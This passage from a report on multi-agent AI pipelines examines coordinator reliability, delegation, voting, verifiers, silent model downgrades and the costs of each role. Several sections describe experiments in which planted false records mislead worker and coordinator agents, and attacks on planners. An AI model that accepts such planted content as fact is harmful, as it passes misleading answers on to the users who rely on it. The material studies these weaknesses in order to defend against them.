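The title slightly overstates the result. With several false records, Claude Code failed much less often than Haiku did alone, so the coordinator rejected many of the false claims. In the other two comparisons with the weak model, the system was only 1 to 8 points better than its weakest agent.

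Even strong coordinators sometimes did badly without delegating. With another type of false record, GPT-5.6-sol gave the false answer in 172 of 180 trials when it read the files itself, so delegation could add at most eight more failures. When Wang and Mannby removed the signs that a record was false, both commercial systems failed at least 96% of the time, whether or not they delegated. Delegation can therefore make a careful coordinator less reliable, but only on false records it could have caught by reading the files itself.

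What the worker leaves out may partly explain this. When Opus 5 read several false records itself, it mentioned a warning sign in all 180 trials, but the weaker worker's report mentioned it in only 96. The system then gave the false answer in 22% of the trials where the report included the warning and 64% of those where it didn't. But in the test with one false record, leaving out the warning didn't predict failure, so omissions can't be the whole explanation.

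The coordinator also seems to check less when it delegates. In the test with several false records, it took an average of 6.3 turns using tools when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to verify a claim, though they didn't test this separately. When they tested the effect of the channel, the systems accepted a false report in 85% of trials if it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in 46% if the identical text arrived as a message from a peer. A coordinator may treat reports as established facts just because they come from its workers.

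In another test, a third agent had to combine reports without seeing the original source. Five models in this role, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When they could see the source, they made no errors in 780 trials. Better judgement is therefore of little use to a coordinator that can't check reports against the source.

Rates may be lower in practice. Wang and Mannby designed the false records so that only careful readers would recognise them as false, and they prevented or discouraged the coordinators from opening the files. The attack failed in a code repository, where checking a claim was easy. Repeated trials on the same fact also gave different results 13% of the time, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between strong and weak workers is far too large to be noise.

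### A downgrade that looks free

The same experiment shows why an accuracy test can miss the harm done by a weaker worker. Delegating to the weaker model caused no errors in 180 tasks in either commercial product when all the records were genuine. A builder testing Haiku 4.5 on those records would have concluded that the downgrade was safe, but when false records were present, replacing the strong worker with Haiku raised the failure rate from zero to between 11% and 42%.

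The very small search workers that Cai and colleagues tested seem similarly worthwhile, but the test used an archived copy of Wikipedia, and nobody was trying to mislead the workers. It can't show how the same small model would handle a page written to deceive it.

Testing on a realistic mix of tasks might not reveal the problem. If one task in a thousand involved planted information, a 41-point rise in the failure rate on such tasks would lower average success by only 0.04 points. But an attacker can choose which task to target, and it may be one where a wrong answer is very harmful. The builder needs to measure the drop *S* − *S*ᵢ separately on tasks that contain misleading material.

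Any role that reads material outsiders can write to needs watching for security. In the research assistant, that role belongs to the search workers, even if the coordinator matters more for ordinary accuracy. The coordinator needs watching too, since attacks on the planner in *PEAR* generally succeeded more often than attacks on the worker.

### Using one agent instead

If handoffs lose evidence and coordinators accept false reports, a builder could instead give the whole task to one agent. Whether this improves accuracy depends heavily on the task. The next table shows average success in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

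| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Best type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 31.8% | About 32% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
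| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to split between agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting is harder to split, because each action changes the materials available for the next. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did useful work, and the coordination used up part of the shared budget.

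Kim and colleagues estimate that additional agents usually stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-nano solved 5% alone and 25% to 35% in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and 30% to 55% in teams. In 94% of the configurations used to check it, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule rather than a universal principle.

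Even as a practical rule, it needs some caution, because the checks used only 20 tasks per configuration and a typical score has a margin of error of about 20 points. A single agent that scores badly by chance will be easy to beat, and the reverse is true of one that scores well, so the rule looks more accurate than it is. Decentralised teams also improved on the single agent in WorkBench, even though its score was already well above the threshold.

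Better models can still benefit from working in teams. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the tasks alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Choosing the best of four teams overstates the benefit somewhat, but the 14-point gains for the two Gemini models are substantial.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the cost of splitting information more directly. They gave a model all the information for a task, then gave two copies of the model half of it each and let them talk. The tax is the single model's score minus the pair's. Across 11 models and 32 tasks, the weakest models lost roughly half their success when working in pairs. More capable models lost less, but even the best lost some.

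The agents failed mostly at communication. They made up facts, didn't ask for what they were missing, didn't combine the two halves, or accepted the other agent's answer without working it out again. Instructions aimed at these habits recovered a substantial part of the loss. However, Sun and colleagues chose tasks that one agent could solve easily, so dividing the work had little chance to help. Their pairs also had no coordinator.

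Splitting the work also hurt in two more practical settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together performed worse than one alone. In a simulated Mars rover task from *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration*, teams raised more false alarms about hazards than single agents did. With GPT-5.5, teams reported an average of 6.1 hazards that weren't on the expected list, compared with 3.8 for single agents. With GPT-4o, the figures were 5.5 and 1.5.

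A single agent avoids these handoffs, but it is a single point of failure unless another copy can take over, and its model's abilities limit every part of the task. It must also hold everything it reads in one context, which is the problem that leads many builders to use a pipeline. It also loses the savings from using cheaper models as workers, because the model that plans must do all the reading.

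A team probably makes sense for the city comparison because the work divides cleanly. For a short task with untrusted documents, one strong agent may be better, since Opus 5 almost never accepted the false claims in the table above when it read the files itself. That protection depends on the model and the type of false information. GPT-5.6-sol accepted one type of false record in 96% of trials while working alone, and a single-agent design has no second agent that might catch the error.

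## Backing up and checking the critical agent

Builders can guard a pipeline against its coordinator's failures by keeping a spare coordinator, having several coordinators plan the same task, or having another agent check the plan. These methods cover different failures, and most add an agent that can itself make mistakes.

### Spares for agents that stop

Visible failures are the easiest to cover. *Multi-Agent System for Orchestrating Retrieval and Multimodal Reasoning in Cloud Environments* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether news images match their captions. Three models, each with about 70 billion parameters, judge the evidence, and three models with about 30 billion each serve as spares. If an agent times out or returns invalid output, ordinary software activates the spares. When the researchers forced agents to fail, accuracy stayed largely stable,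 even though the spares were weaker.

Spares cost little because they run only when something breaks, but a plausible wrong plan doesn't activate them.

### Several coordinators and common-cause failure

A builder could protect against bad plans by having two coordinators plan every task independently and adding a selector, an agent that chooses between the plans. Jiang and colleagues found that the executor cost six times as much as the planner. At that ratio, a second planner would add about 14% to the bill, plus the cost of the selector. A coordinator that also reads the workers' reports would cost more to duplicate.

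The benefit depends on whether the coordinators fail on the same tasks. If each fails on 20% of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Common-cause failures raise that figure, and engineers often estimate by how much with the beta-factor model. The model assumes that a share *β* of each component's failures comes from causes that affect every copy at once, and that the rest are independent. If each copy fails with probability *q*, two copies both fail with a probability of about

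*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

With *q* = 0.2 and half of the failures coming from shared causes, this is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, or 11%. A third coordinator would lower it only to about 10.1%, because adding copies doesn't help with the 10% of tasks on which they all fail together.

A good selector is also essential. In the 11% case, both coordinators are right on 71% of tasks and exactly one is right on another 18%. A selector that always picks the better plan raises success from a single coordinator's 80% to 89%. One that picks at random chooses correctly on only half of that 18%, which leaves success at 80%.

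### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the versions vote on each output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict.

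In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

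Voting still helped, though it can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

Language models share many mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate overall. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's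 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Panels of model judges have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects such measurements to the beta-factor example. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

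*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two coordinators each fail on 20% of tasks, assuming that half of the failures have shared causes gives a correlation of about 0.44. This seems realistic, because Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured average correlations between 0.25 and 0.53 on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and code. In that range, both coordinators would fail on 8% to 12% of tasks. The tests used questions with known answers, and correlations between plans could be higher or lower.

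Using models from different companies, a common remedy, may help less than builders expect. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates matter about as much as the correlation, so a second coordinator that differs more from the first but is less accurate may not help.

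Chen's voting results lead to a similar conclusion. On a hard set of questions, majority votes of three models were on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in each trio, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When the models were about equally accurate, a mixed trio beat three answers from the best model by about 3 points.

Open-ended tasks also seem to produce more shared failures. When Chen gave models 79 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the answer options were removed, every model failed the same 10. Planning has no answer options either, so it probably resembles the second case.

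### Voting on small steps

Voting works much better on small steps whose answers a program can compare. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the task allowed no errors.

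Each agent made one move. It received the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy, and it returned the next move and the new position. For every move, copies of GPT-4.1-mini kept answering until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, the winning answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

where *k* is the required lead. The formula assumes that votes are independent and that all wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. With *p* = 0.999, a run without voting has practically no chance of getting a million moves right. With a lead of three votes, the chance is about 99.9%. The actual system made every move correctly.

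To keep errors from coinciding, Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, both signs of confused reasoning. This noticeably reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one step still needed 18 rounds.

The experiment did not test planning, because the researchers defined the steps and supplied the strategy. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model divides the task into steps. Five agents running different models each produce an answer for every step. Software groups answers with similar meanings and chooses the largest group. If the vote is close, the system adds as many as eight more agents.

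Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps, using models that individually err on 5% of steps. According to their appendix, this figure comes from a formula that assumes independent errors, but that formula gives about 1 per million for 13 agents. They also report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, which gives about 4,000 errors per million in their formula for correlated errors. That would still be far fewer than the 50,000 from a single model, but it is more than a thousand times the reported rate.

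Even perfect voting on the steps wouldn't protect against a bad plan, because a single planner writes the list of steps and no other agent votes on it. If that list is fatally wrong for 20% of tasks, the system can succeed on at most 80%, however many agents carry out each step.

Voting on whole plans is difficult because it is hard to tell which plans agree. One sound plan for the city comparison might have three parts and another six. A plan to find what each city spent differs by only one word from a plan to find what each city budgeted, so software that groups similar texts might count them as votes for the same plan. A builder could instead hold votes on individual decisions with short answers, such as whether the user wants spending or budgets. This would correct an occasional slip, but not a misreading that most of the models share.

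### Checking the plan before work starts

A verifier can check a plan before the workers start on it. Jiang and colleagues tested this on MCP-Atlas, the benchmark of open-ended tool use, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor. The verifier looked for missing steps, steps the executor couldn't carry out, and incorrect dependencies between steps. They told it to approve the plan unless it found a concrete defect. If it found one, the planner revised the plan, up to twice.

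| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 as verifier | GPT-5.4 as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

With this executor, GPT-5.4 was the better planner. As a verifier, it raised the accuracy of GLM-5.1's plans by 14 points, to slightly above that of the best two-agent team. The three-agent team also cost less per task, because checking a short plan takes less work than writing one. When the roles were reversed, GLM-5.1 lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4's plans by 5 points.

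Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it could plan better than the planner. That is a sensible starting point, but GLM-5.1 also gained nearly 5 points by checking its own plans. The 3-point lead over the best two-agent team could be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the 14-point gain.

False alarms are a likely reason a weak verifier does harm. Suppose that 80% of plans are good. The verifier catches half of the bad ones, and half of the resulting revisions fix the problem, which raises the share of good plans by 5 percentage points. If it also rejects 10% of the good plans, and half of those revisions introduce a mistake, the system loses 4 points. If it rejects 20%, the system loses 8 points and does worse than it would without a verifier. Good plans outnumber bad ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit.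 This supports the decision to make approval the default.

### Checks written by the planner

A verifier can also check the workers' results, but it needs criteria for a correct result. In VeriMAP, the system described in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the planner writes those criteria as checks along with the plan. Some checks are short programs that test a result's format or value, and others are written instructions for a verifier model. A worker gets up to three attempts at each part of the plan. If all three fail, the planner uses the record of what went wrong to write a new plan, with a limit of five rounds.

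The next table compares VeriMAP with simpler systems. GPT-4.1 ran alone or served as the planner, and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini was the worker. The general verifier received only the instruction and context for each part.

| Test | GPT-4.1 alone | Team without a verifier | Team with a general verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad maths | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |
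| Hard programming tasks | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Questions about news articles | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |

The planner's checks made up for much of the damage done by weak workers, but on both maths tests the whole system did barely better than GPT-4.1 alone.

The planner's checks helped on one olympiad problem, where the task was to find a value of *x* that never solves an equation, whatever the value of another number, *a*. The worker proposed 2 and −2, but −2 solves the equation for every *a*. The general verifier accepted −2. A later step in VeriMAP's plan ran a program that tested the candidates against the original equation and exposed the error.

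VeriMAP still accepted a wrong result in 55.4% of cases on the olympiad problems. The accuracy figures suggest that this is a share of all tasks, which would mean that about 94% of the wrong final answers had passed every check. On the hard programming tasks, where a program can run the worker's code, it accepted a wrong result in 23.0% of cases, or about 39% of the wrong answers on the same reading. The stricter checks there also rejected correct work in 21.6% of cases.

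The system also depends heavily on its planner, as its designers acknowledge. It solved 68.4% of the olympiad problems with o3 as the planner and 47.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. On the news questions, o3 scored 10 points lower with its own checks than with the general verifier, and Claude scored 14 points lower. If a planner confuses spending with budgets, it will probably also write a check that the report contains a budget figure. The workers' correct budget reports then pass because the plan and the check contain the same mistake.

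### Letting agents challenge one another

Agents can also catch errors while the work is under way. Huang and colleagues, who ran the experiments with deliberately faulty agents described in the previous section, tested two ways to do this. Their Challenger method adds instructions that let each agent question the messages it receives. Their Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects the messages between the others.

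In tests on two vulnerable systems, one linear and one flat, the two methods together recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to the faulty agent.

The setup favoured the Inspector because only one agent was faulty. In a real pipeline, the Inspector may share the other agents' mistakes. It also needs an extra model call for each message it reviews. The Challenger method takes less compute, but workers can't use it to catch a misread question unless they also receive the original question.

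### Replanning, checkpoints and human approval

After an agent detects an error, the system has to recover from it. Retrying the same step can help if the worker made a random mistake, as the earlier retry calculation showed, but a bad plan needs replacing. In VeriMAP, replanning raised accuracy by about 9 points on both the olympiad problems and the hard programming tasks. With the general verifier, replanning added 5 points on the olympiad problems and nothing on the programming tasks, because that verifier accepted nearly all the wrong programs and so rarely triggered replanning.

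Replanning can repeat a lot of work because VeriMAP starts again from the top of each new plan. Checkpoints can avoid some of this repetition. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe their company's data-analysis system in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*. The system saves the complete state of every agent after each phase, so a user can return to any saved point and try a different approach. In the research assistant, a checkpoint before the answer is written would let the system correct a calculation without repeating the searches. If the coordinator had asked for budgets, though, the only useful checkpoint would be the one before the workers started.

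In the same system, the planner writes a plan and criteria for success, and work begins only after the user approves both. Critic agents, which usually run on a different company's models, can then veto any result that doesn't meet the criteria. If a team keeps failing or the critics contradict one another, the system hands the problem to a person.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that the system caught more than 90% of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6% across 522 sessions. The error count presumably leaves out errors that neither a critic nor a user noticed, so the true share caught is probably lower.

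User approval is especially useful for catching misread questions, because users know what they meant. Someone who wanted spending figures could spot the word "budget" in a short plan within seconds. This check can work even if language models tend to make the same mistakes. However, the system has to wait for the user, and the check works only if the user reads the plan carefully. It also does little for users who don't know enough about the subject to recognise a bad plan.

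### When the checker becomes the weak point

A selector or verifier can itself become a single point of failure. If the software waits for the verifier's approval and the verifier crashes, the run stops. A builder can avoid this by letting the plan through after a time limit, or by using the first coordinator's plan when the selector doesn't respond. The system then runs without that protection for a while. For a report on cycle lanes, that is probably better than no answer, but for a bank transfer, stopping would be safer.

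The verifier can also become the capability bottleneck. The AgentCARD table above contains all four combinations of GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 as planner and verifier, which is enough to calculate Shapley values. Changing the verifier from GLM-5.1 to GPT-5.4 raises accuracy by an average of 7.2 points, while the same change in the planner lowers it by 1.3. With GPT-5.4 checking the plans, the weaker planner did at least as well as the stronger one. The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of planner, at least on this benchmark and with these two models.

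A selector can do less harm than a verifier that can demand revisions, because it affects the result only when the coordinators disagree about something important. In the earlier example, one coordinator is right and the other wrong on 18% of tasks, so success would still be 71% even if the selector always chose the worse plan. The verifier's harm isn't limited in this way, because it can also spoil plans that every coordinator got right.

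Adding a second verifier to check the first brings back the problem of shared errors. A builder can find some of these errors without knowing the right answers by using a method from Gorbett and colleagues. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and count how often both models accept both claims. Each such case is definitely a shared error, because the two claims can't both be true. The method misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

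A similar test might work for plans. The builder could show the verifier the question about cycle-lane spending twice, once with a plan to find spending and once with a plan to find budgets. If the verifier approves both, the builder can't rely on it to catch that mistake, however well it does on other plans.

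## Choosing, replacing and monitoring models role by role

Spares and verifiers can protect a coordinator only if its model is good enough for the job, and that model may change later. The builder may switch to a cheaper one. An outage, a router or a supplier's decision can also change the model, often without causing an error.

### How a role ends up with a weaker model

At the April 2026 prices that Jiang and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while MiniMax-M2.7 cost $0.40 and $1.60. Switching every role from Opus to MiniMax at once would cut the price per token by more than 90%, but if the answers got worse, the builder wouldn't know which role's change had caused it.

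Software can also switch to a second model when the first stops responding. This works well if the second model can do the job. Otherwise, the second model produces a wrong plan that looks plausible, where without the switch the failure would have been visible.

Routers choose a model for each request, sometimes to save money. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a commercial service that looks like a single model but passes work to a changing set of models from several companies. A builder who uses it as the coordinator doesn't decide which model plans each task, although customers can exclude particular models from the standard version.

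A coordinator can also choose weaker models as its workers. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) let GPT-5 call several other models for help, and it mostly called the weaker GPT-5-mini. It scored 21.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines, compared with 35.1% when it had only basic tools, such as search and a code interpreter.

Finally, a model may become unavailable. *When Cloud Agents Meet Device Agents* (Rainone, Belli and colleagues, 2026) mentions this risk as one reason people run models on their own hardware. Sakana AI cites export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case in which access changed suddenly, though it sells Fugu as a remedy. A replacement may be newer and stronger overall but worse in a particular role, as Claude Opus 4.5 was when it planned for a small executor in *DCAS*.

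### Losses of quality that nobody announced

A model can also get worse while keeping the same name. Anthropic described such problems in detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

| What went wrong | Models affected | Start | Fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (30 days) |
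| A server setting caused stray foreign characters and obvious code errors | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September (8 days) |
| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus (about 9 and 17 days) |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March 2026 | 7 April (34 days) |
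| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 26 March 2026 | 10 April (15 days) |
| A new instruction limited the length of responses | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 20 April (4 days) |

The first bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad responses.

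A pipeline is more exposed to such a bug than a single agent is. Suppose each of the research assistant's five agents has its own conversation, and each conversation has an independent chance of reaching a faulty server. If that chance is 0.8%, about 4% of runs would include at least one affected agent. If it is 16%, about 58% of runs would, and the coordinator would be affected in 16% of runs. A retry within the same conversation would probably go to the same faulty server.

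Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August because the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison quoted the first bug's dates from the company's public incident page in *Anthropic status* (2025) on 9 September, five weeks after the bug began. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on that page, *Model output quality* (2025).

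The 2026 problems came from the harness around the models. They affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not developers who called the same models directly through the API. The harness changes weren't downgrades in the sense used here, because the model stayed the same, but they could weaken a role just as much.

The length limit shows how a small change can pass testing and still lower quality. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of tests, but after the release one evaluation from a broader set showed a 3% drop. In a pipeline, such a limit could also shorten workers' reports to the coordinator.

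These accounts cover one company that chose to publish its mistakes. They don't show how often such problems happen or whether other providers have fewer of them.

### Why a valid plan can still be a bad one

A model is easy to replace when the new one has the same interface, meaning that it accepts the same input and produces output in the same format. The research assistant's interface might require every assignment to contain a city, a period, a currency and a preferred source. Software can check that all four are present, but an assignment from a weaker coordinator can include them and still describe the wrong research.

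If it asks for budgets instead of spending, every agent can pass its own test:

| What the builder tests | What counts as a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Each assignment has all the required parts | Pass |
| Workers | Each figure matches the city's published budget | Pass |
| Report writer | The calculation and ranking follow from the reports | Pass |
| Whole system | The answer names the city that spent the most | May fail |

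A stricter test of the coordinator could catch this mistake by comparing its assignments with the user's question. But even a good plan may not suit every worker. Jiang and colleagues found that on open tool-use tasks, DeepSeek-v4-pro planning for Hunyuan-3-preview succeeded 65.8% of the time, but the success rate fell to 31.1% when the models swapped roles. MiniMax-M2.7 was the best executor for GPT-5.4's plans, but with DeepSeek's plans it succeeded 57.6% of the time, less often than Hunyuan. A builder who chooses the best planner and the best executor separately therefore may not get the best team.

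Ordinary software has the same problem where its parts meet. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning involved Claude Code's handling of context, the API and the model's extended thinking. It got past human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and end-to-end tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An end-to-end test can't catch a fault that its tasks never trigger. A pipeline that waits for a user to approve its plan could easily be idle for that long.

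### What each role costs

AgentCARD's executors typically cost six times as much as its planners, as mentioned earlier, mainly because they reread a growing record of tool results at every step. This makes a more expensive planner fairly affordable. If the executor costs *r* times as much as the planner, making the planner *k* times as expensive raises the total cost by

(*k* − 1) / (1 + *r*)

and making the executor *k* times as expensive raises it by *r* times that amount. The table shows the effect of tripling the cost of one role, using the typical ratios from three of the domains.

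| Domain | Executor's cost relative to planner's | Planner costs three times as much | Executor costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records | 2.1 | Total rises 65% | Total rises 135% |
| Financial documents | 6.2 | Total rises 28% | Total rises 172% |
| Mathematics | 13.8 | Total rises 14% | Total rises 186% |

The ratio may be lower in the research assistant, whose coordinator also reads reports and assigns further work. A different plan can change how much work the executor does.

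The best mixed teams were often much cheaper than teams that used one model for both roles. The first model in each pair below is the planner.

| Domain | Mixed team | Success | Cost per task | Same model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical records | GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 | 93.3% | $0.011 | Claude Opus 4.6: 93.3% at about 6 times the cost |
| Financial documents | Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B | 60.0% | $0.009 | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.3% at 23 times the cost |
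| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | $0.108 | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.2% at 12 times the cost |
| Open tool use | GPT-5.4, MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4% | $0.042 | GLM-5.1: 72.4% at about twice the cost |

The mathematics result is the clearest case for paying more for the planner. Using a much smaller model than Claude as the executor cut costs by over 90% with no measurable loss. But on financial documents, a very small planner was enough.

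The costs for the Qwen models assume that the builder rents the hardware and keeps it busy with many tasks at once. Running one task at a time would cost about 1.9 times as much. The winning scores are slightly too high because Jiang and colleagues picked them from many combinations. When they chose teams using half the tasks and tested them on the other half, the table's teams for clinical records, mathematics and open tool use scored only 0.4 to 0.6 points lower.

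### Small workers and hybrid systems

Like the small search worker that Cai and colleagues trained, the model in *Terminus-4B* matches larger models in its role. It runs terminal commands for a coding agent and handles long outputs such as build logs, so the main agent doesn't have to read them. Garg, Nitin and Huang trained the 4-billion-parameter model first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, using a language model to grade its work.

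The small worker cut the main agent's token use by up to about 30% compared with having no such worker, without reducing performance on two software engineering tests. It often outperformed much larger models in this role. The 30% saving isn't all due to training, though, because any worker that keeps build logs away from the main agent would save some tokens.

Small workers can also run on a user's own laptop or phone while a larger model supervises them over the internet. Rainone and colleagues tested two such designs, with GPT-4o as the supervisor and Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters as the worker. In one, the supervisor writes a plan, checks the worker's progress at regular intervals and replaces the plan if necessary. In the other, the worker starts without a plan. If the worker stalls or goes wrong, the supervisor steps in and replaces its history with a short summary and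 some advice.

They used two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and a set of tasks in simulated phone apps. In every case, some combination of design and checking interval beat the small model alone and cost less than GPT-4o alone. The best design depended on the task, and using the supervisor more didn't consistently help.

Without a connection to the supervisor, the first design has no initial plan. In the second, the worker already has the user's request and could continue alone, probably with worse results, so the supervisor would not be a single point of failure. Rainone and colleagues didn't test an outage, so this is an inference from the design.

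### Small trained coordinators

Even a coordinator can be small if it has the right training. Su and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to coordinate search tools, code tools and other language models. The training rewarded correct answers, low cost, speed and attention to the user's preferences about tools. They then compared coordinators that all had the same tools and models available:

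| Coordinator | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES (factual questions) | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B model | 37.1% | 76.3% | 9.2 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6% | 72.8% | 52.5 cents |
| Same 8B model, untrained | 30.6% | 68.9% | 27.6 cents |
| GPT-5 | 21.2% | 57.5% | 17.8 cents |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones score much higher on Humanity's Last Exam, but the comparison between coordinators is still useful. Training raised the small model's score by 6.5 points and cut its cost by two thirds. Even without training, it beat GPT-5 as coordinator, probably because it often passed the work to GPT-5, while GPT-5 passed it to GPT-5-mini.

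The trained coordinator still depended heavily on its workers. When Su and colleagues gave it a different set of models without GPT-5, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0%. With each set, it scored about 2 points more than the set's leading model did with only basic tools (35.1% for GPT-5 and 19.8% for Claude Opus 4.1). The small coordinator seems to have added a little accuracy and saved a lot of money.

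*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sakana AI system with a 7-billion-parameter coordinator trained on 960 problems. The coordinator writes up to five sub-tasks, assigns each to a model and decides which earlier results that model can see. During training, an unreadable plan received a reward of 0, a readable plan that led to a wrong answer received 0.5, and one that led to the right answer received 1. On each of seven tests, the system scored 0.4 to 2.7 points higher than the best single model for that test.

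*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used an even smaller coordinator, with 0.6 billion parameters. At each turn, the coordinator only picks one of seven models and assigns it to plan, work or verify. The software ignores any text the coordinator writes. A larger model divides the task, and the run ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after a fixed number of turns. The small model therefore does mainly one of the coordinator's four usual jobs, assigning the work.

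The coordinator's choices still mattered. The system averaged 70.4% on four tests when the coordinator chose both the model and the role. The average was 67.0% when it could choose only the model. When Xu and colleagues sent every request to the same model and let the coordinator choose only the role, the average was 61.1% to 66.0%, depending on the model.

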